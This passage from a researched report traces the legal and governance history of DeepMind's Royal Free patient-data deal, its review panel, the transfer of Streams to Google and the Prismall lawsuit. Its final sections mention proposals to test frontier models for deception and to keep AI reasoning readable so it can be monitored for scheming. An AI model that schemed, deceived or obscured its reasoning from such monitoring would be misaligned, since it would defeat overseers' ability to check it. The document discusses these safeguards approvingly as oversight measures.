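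Powles and Hodson complained that Denham had accepted DeepMind's description of itself and made "no positive finding". This goes too far, because her letter gave her view that the trust "has retained its data controller responsibilities throughout my office's investigation". But that wording covers only the investigation, which began months after the agreement and the first transfer. A&O Shearman quoted her conclusion on the point without supporting reasoning. The case for joint control in 2015 is therefore arguable, and her ruling did little to settle it. If she had found joint control, DeepMind would have shared the blame, but the hospital would have been no less at fault.

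### DeepMind's admission and the 2018 audit

DeepMind responded on the day of the ruling. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) noted that the findings were about the Royal Free but said that the company also had to reflect on its own actions. They wrote that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and of the rules on patient records, and had also misjudged how much people might fear a well-known technology company working in health. It had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians, when it should also have answered to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They also called it a mistake not to have publicised the work when it began in 2015.

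The apology was fuller than companies usually give, but it was for poor judgement and secrecy. Suleyman and King did not say that DeepMind had broken the law or held too much data, and they said nobody had raised any issue about the "safety or security" of the records. There is no sign of a leak, but the trust had breached the Act's security principle because its contract with Google was too weak.

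The apology did not end the argument with Powles and Hodson. Kun received a second letter from DeepMind on 28 July, less than four weeks later. According to Powles and Hodson, DeepMind used the ruling against them, saying the Commissioner had in part come to "completely different conclusions". They replied that the only difference was over whether DeepMind was a processor. The Commissioner had largely agreed with them on openness and the amount of data.

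The trust hired the law firm Linklaters to conduct the audit, which the firm finished in May 2018. Royal Free London announced the main conclusion, that its use of Streams was lawful and complied with data protection law, although there was room for improvement. The auditors also concluded that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams, under the trust's direction, and that the app contained no artificial intelligence. Until then, outsiders had only DeepMind's word for this. The audit was not fully independent, because Linklaters was working for the trust, but it was much better evidence than a press statement.

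The audit's conclusion was about the live service. By 2018 clinicians had been using Streams to treat patients for more than a year, so Caldicott's objection to the tests no longer applied. The audit therefore did not overturn the 2017 ruling, which was about records used in testing in 2015 and 2016. The trust could have broken the law during testing and still complied with it later, using much the same data.

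Caldicott and her panel still disagreed with one of the auditors' key arguments. Linklaters used the clinician's conscience to judge whether the hospital had breached confidentiality, whereas Caldicott held that the test was what the patient would reasonably expect. A doctor who shares records in good faith to improve care would have a strong defence under Linklaters' test even if the patients would be astonished to hear of it, but not under Caldicott's. Caldicott wrote to the Commissioner to object, but the Commissioner did not reopen the case. In July 2019 the Commissioner's office accepted that the trust had done everything in the undertaking and said it had "no further outstanding concerns" about the current use of data in Streams.

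### The Guardian and the question of blame

The Guardian's headline on the day of the ruling, *Royal Free breached UK data law in 1.6m patient deal with Google’s DeepMind* (2017), correctly named the hospital as the party that broke the law and DeepMind as the other party to the deal. "Breached" was also accurate, because the Commissioner had by then found a failure to comply with the Act. The word would have been premature in May, when there was only Caldicott's opinion that the legal basis was "inappropriate".

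Others were less careful about who had broken the law. Health Data Management's *Google’s DeepMind violated UK law in use of patient data* named the wrong party in its headline, although the article correctly reported that the hospital had improperly shared the records. medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* blamed the deal, which is defensible. But in another post that month, medConfidential wrote that DeepMind "remains in clear breach of UK privacy laws", which the Commissioner had not found. Campaigners had reason to think that the company had got off lightly, but the accurate complaint was that the law made the hospital answer for a project it had run jointly with DeepMind.

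Powles and Hodson had relied on the Guardian's launch report of February 2016, and King and his colleagues cited the same article against them. The article reported Suleyman's hope of adding alerts for sepsis and his remark that the absence of AI "may change in the future", so King and his colleagues thought DeepMind had never hidden its wider ambitions. Powles and Hodson answered that data protection law does not treat a hope as a purpose. Whatever plans a company describes to a newspaper, it can hold patients' records only for the purpose it has given for them, and the purpose DeepMind gave was kidney injury.

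## DeepMind's promises on ethics and safety, 2014–2026

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind pushed for an ethics board to set rules for how Google could use its technology. DeepMind's founders also reportedly obtained a condition barring military use of the technology. Outsiders could not enforce either arrangement, or even check that the board had met, because the companies declined to name its members. On 26 January 2017 the Guardian ran an article by Alex Hern headed "Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?" Neither company has said that the board ever discussed the Royal Free agreement.

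### The health review panel

DeepMind was much more open about the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, which it set up in 2016 to review its health work. Suleyman personally chose its nine members. The panel described its terms in its first report, and they were unusually free for a company's own reviewers. DeepMind gave the members £50,000 a year, and they could hire any outside expert without asking. They signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. But they could only make recommendations, which DeepMind could ignore.

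For the July 2017 report, the reviewers commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve and a security review from First Base Technologies. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. First Base found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. The reviewers criticised the unclear wording of the 2015 agreement and said DeepMind had talked too little to the public about its links with Google.

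The legal opinion gave DeepMind only limited clearance. It treated any breach during testing as the hospital's responsibility, and the panel had no role in reviewing the hospital. The reviewers therefore published a report on the Royal Free deal without saying whether the transfer had been lawful, a question the Information Commissioner had ruled on the day before.

By its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had drawn up 12 principles on matters such as privacy, reasonable profit and avoiding monopoly, which went further than the law. DeepMind agreed that the panel could judge it by them. The reviewers also wanted to know how the health business would make money. They saw no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, but DeepMind had not settled on a business model. They warned that people would suspect a hidden motive if the company stayed silent.

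The panel's terms were also changing. Members had worked unpaid as a sign of their independence, but would now receive £6,157 a year. This was reasonable, since few people can do a demanding job for nothing. The new appointment rules are harder to defend, because the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of Applied AI, then Suleyman, would make the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

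One of Suleyman's promises from 2016 was a system that would let hospitals verify who had looked at a record. King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the company was still "continuing to build" it.

In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had disbanded the panel after disagreements. Slashdot summarised the story in *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*. When the health team completed its move to Google five months later, the reviewers who had asked the most pointed questions about it were no longer in place.

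DeepMind had also set up a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. The Guardian covered the launch under the headline "DeepMind announces ethics group to focus on problems of AI". The unit studied the effects of AI on society and had no authority over DeepMind's contracts with hospitals.

### Keeping patient data apart from Google

In 2016 Suleyman promised that patient records would not be linked to or associated with Google's accounts, "products or services". By 2018 DeepMind's website gave a shorter version of the promise, saying that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services".

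In their June 2018 report, the reviewers asked whether anyone could rely on this promise. DeepMind's breast-screening research was going to use a Google cloud service, which some people might think already broke it. The reviewers did not consider the service unsafe, but they wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

The reviewers also asked what would happen if Alphabet, which owns both Google and DeepMind, told the health team to break a promise, or if a new chief executive took a different view. The law and the contracts would still apply, but promises that went further than the law might not last. The reviewers therefore urged DeepMind to find a way to entrench its separation from Alphabet.

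King replied that hospitals "remain in full control of the data at all times", and that DeepMind's contracts bound it to use the data only on the hospitals' instructions. The contracts gave real protection because hospitals could enforce them. But the reviewers had asked about the promises that were not legally binding, and King offered no new way to secure those.

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. They called the move "a major milestone" and hoped to turn Streams into an AI-powered assistant for doctors and nurses everywhere. They said the team would stay in London under King and patient data would remain under the hospitals' "strict control".

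The Guardian's headline the next day was "Google 'betrays patient trust' with DeepMind Health move", with quotation marks attributing the charge to someone else. Julia Powles, who had co-written the 2017 study of the deal, spoke to the paper for its coverage. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* also quoted her calling the move "totally unacceptable". She wrote on Twitter that DeepMind had promised never to connect people's identifiable health data to Google and had now announced "exactly that", according to Slashdot's *Google Accused of 'Trust Demolition' Over Health App* (2018).

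DeepMind had announced that its health team would move to another part of Alphabet. Some critics confused this change of corporate owner with linking patients' data. When a company that stores hospital notes becomes part of a larger one, the notes may stay on the same servers and serve the same purpose, under a contract that names the new owner. Linking the data would mean matching those notes with, for example, a patient's email account or search history. No evidence has emerged that anyone matched hospital records with Google accounts.

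Google had already owned DeepMind for almost five years when The Next Web's *Google’s ethical black hole swallows Deepmind’s best intentions* (2018) called the move Google's "acquisition" of Streams, so even "change of owner" overstates what happened. Google UK had also been the Royal Free's contracting party until November 2016. The two companies had never been as separate as many patients probably assumed.

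As far as anyone knows, DeepMind kept its promise to keep patient data away from Google accounts. The promise also covered "products or services", which is more of a problem because Streams was itself about to become a Google product, and the records inside it could hardly avoid being associated with it. Suleyman may have meant products like Gmail and Search, but he hadn't said so, and the reviewers had asked DeepMind to clarify this point.

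City AM's opinion piece *Google and DeepMind are playing fast and loose with society’s trust* compared the move with Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp, when Facebook said it would not share data between the two and later broke that promise. The comparison is a useful warning about what an owner can do later, but it does not show that Google had done the same.

DeepMind mainly replied that its contracts, and the data it processed under them, could not move to Google without the hospitals' consent. It seems to have kept to this. The move took ten months, and in September 2019 DeepMind announced that it had the "full consent and cooperation" of its partners. The Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare and Taunton and Somerset trusts all planned to continue with Streams. Of the six trusts, only Yeovil declined to transfer, according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*.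 Yeovil said it did not need Streams at the time, and did not mention privacy.

The hospitals therefore had a real choice that their patients lacked. DeepMind had made its promise to the public, but only the hospitals had contracts they could use to enforce any of it. The hospitals could also agree to the move on their patients' behalf, and most did.

Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google at the end of 2019. In August 2021 Google confirmed to TechCrunch that it was shutting down Streams, which had not become the AI assistant that its makers described in 2018.

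### The patients' claim and a later NHS contract

The Information Commissioner had ruled only against the hospital. Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million people.

Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the "same interest" in a claim, without the others having to sign up. This suits cases where each person has lost too little to justify suing individually. But in *Lloyd v Google* in 2021, the Supreme Court had made such actions very difficult under data protection law, because each member of the group would have to show damage. A claim for misuse of private information looked more promising, since a court can award damages for the loss of control over information. *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024), a post on the legal blog Panopticon, called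 the case the leading attempt of its kind after *Lloyd*.

Google and DeepMind asked the High Court to end the case without a trial. The court heard the application in March 2023 and ruled for the companies that May, according to the timeline in City AM's *Court rejects appeal in data privacy class action against Google*. Prismall appealed, and three Court of Appeal judges dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2024 (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024).

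The claim failed because of how it grouped the patients. In an action like this, the judge has to ask whether the "lowest common denominator" member of the group would succeed, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explained. One patient's record might show that she has HIV, while another patient might have come in once with a sprained ankle and told all his friends about it online. She might have a strong case by herself, but Prismall was claiming for both on the same basis, so he could rely only on what was true of both.

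According to *All Class, No Action*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Court of Appeal held that some members of the group had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy in their records, or that the intrusion was more than trivial. Narrowing the group to patients with sensitive records would not easily have solved this, because somebody would have had to examine the records one at a time, which a representative action is meant to avoid.

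The Commissioner had criticised the trust for sending so many people's records, but in court the size of the transfer helped the companies, because a larger and more varied group was more likely to include people with weak claims. Neither court held a trial on whether Google or DeepMind had misused anyone's information.

Lawyers mostly read the judgment as bad news for similar cases. BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025) noted that the court itself said such claims would always be very difficult to bring. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), from 5 Essex Chambers, said the judgment had probably ended them. Panopticon thought it less significant, since the appeal judges had done little more than agree with the High Court. A patient with a serious complaint could still sue individually, but would have to find the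 money for a case against Google.

By 2026 the Guardian was covering another dispute about disclosure and patient trust, over the American software company Palantir. In November 2023 NHS England had chosen a group led by Palantir to build its Federated Data Platform, which connects information that hospitals hold in separate systems. The contract was worth up to £330m over seven years. NHS England announced the deal, which the Royal Free had not done with its own, but then published the contract with most of the pages blacked out. It has also assured the public, as Royal Free patients were assured, that the NHS controls the data and the company acts only on the NHS's instructions.

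### Military use and the standards body

DeepMind's more recent promises are about the dangers of AI itself. In 2018 Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, and in February 2025 it removed that commitment. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new principles and argued that democracies should lead AI development. The Guardian's headline was "Google owner drops promise not to use AI for weapons". Google had written the pledge itself, so it could drop it without anyone's permission. Its public principles no longer supported whatever assurances DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014.

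In July 2026 Hassabis called for outside checks on the most capable AI models. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body similar to FINRA, the private organisation that polices US brokers under a federal regulator's supervision. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counted as "Frontier-class". Developers would let it examine these models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. It would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and look for signs of deception.

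Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The AI companies would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

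Such a body could stop a product, which DeepMind's health reviewers never could. It would share one of their weaknesses, because most of its money would probably come from the companies it judged. The idea therefore depended on government backing, and the companies' plans soon moved away from it.

In mid-September, OpenAI said it was working on the proposal with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Less than two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned their own authority.

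A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), added that talks on a partnership with the government had stalled. The authority would open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and operate without government supervision. It would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into detailed standards, and set qualifications for auditors and rules for reporting incidents. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department does now.

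This could still be useful, because detailed standards are easier to check than general promises, and qualified auditors might find problems that a company had missed or chosen not to disclose. But FINRA can discipline brokers because American law gives it that power. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked the authority's findings could presumably ignore them or leave.

Three weeks after Hassabis published the proposal, Alphabet moved him from the daily running of DeepMind to a new science role across the whole group, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). He remained DeepMind's chair. In 2018 the health reviewers had asked how far a new chief executive could change DeepMind's promises, and the same question now applied to the company's commitments on AI safety.

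On 16 September 2026 Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, leads it as managing editor alongside Hassabis and Manyika. In one of the first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep the written reasoning of AI models readable, so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Hassabis had already listed this practice among the things his standards body should check. But a disclaimer on the institute's site describes the essays as their authors' own ideas and not Google's official view, so publishing this one did not commit Google to keeping its models' reasoning readable.
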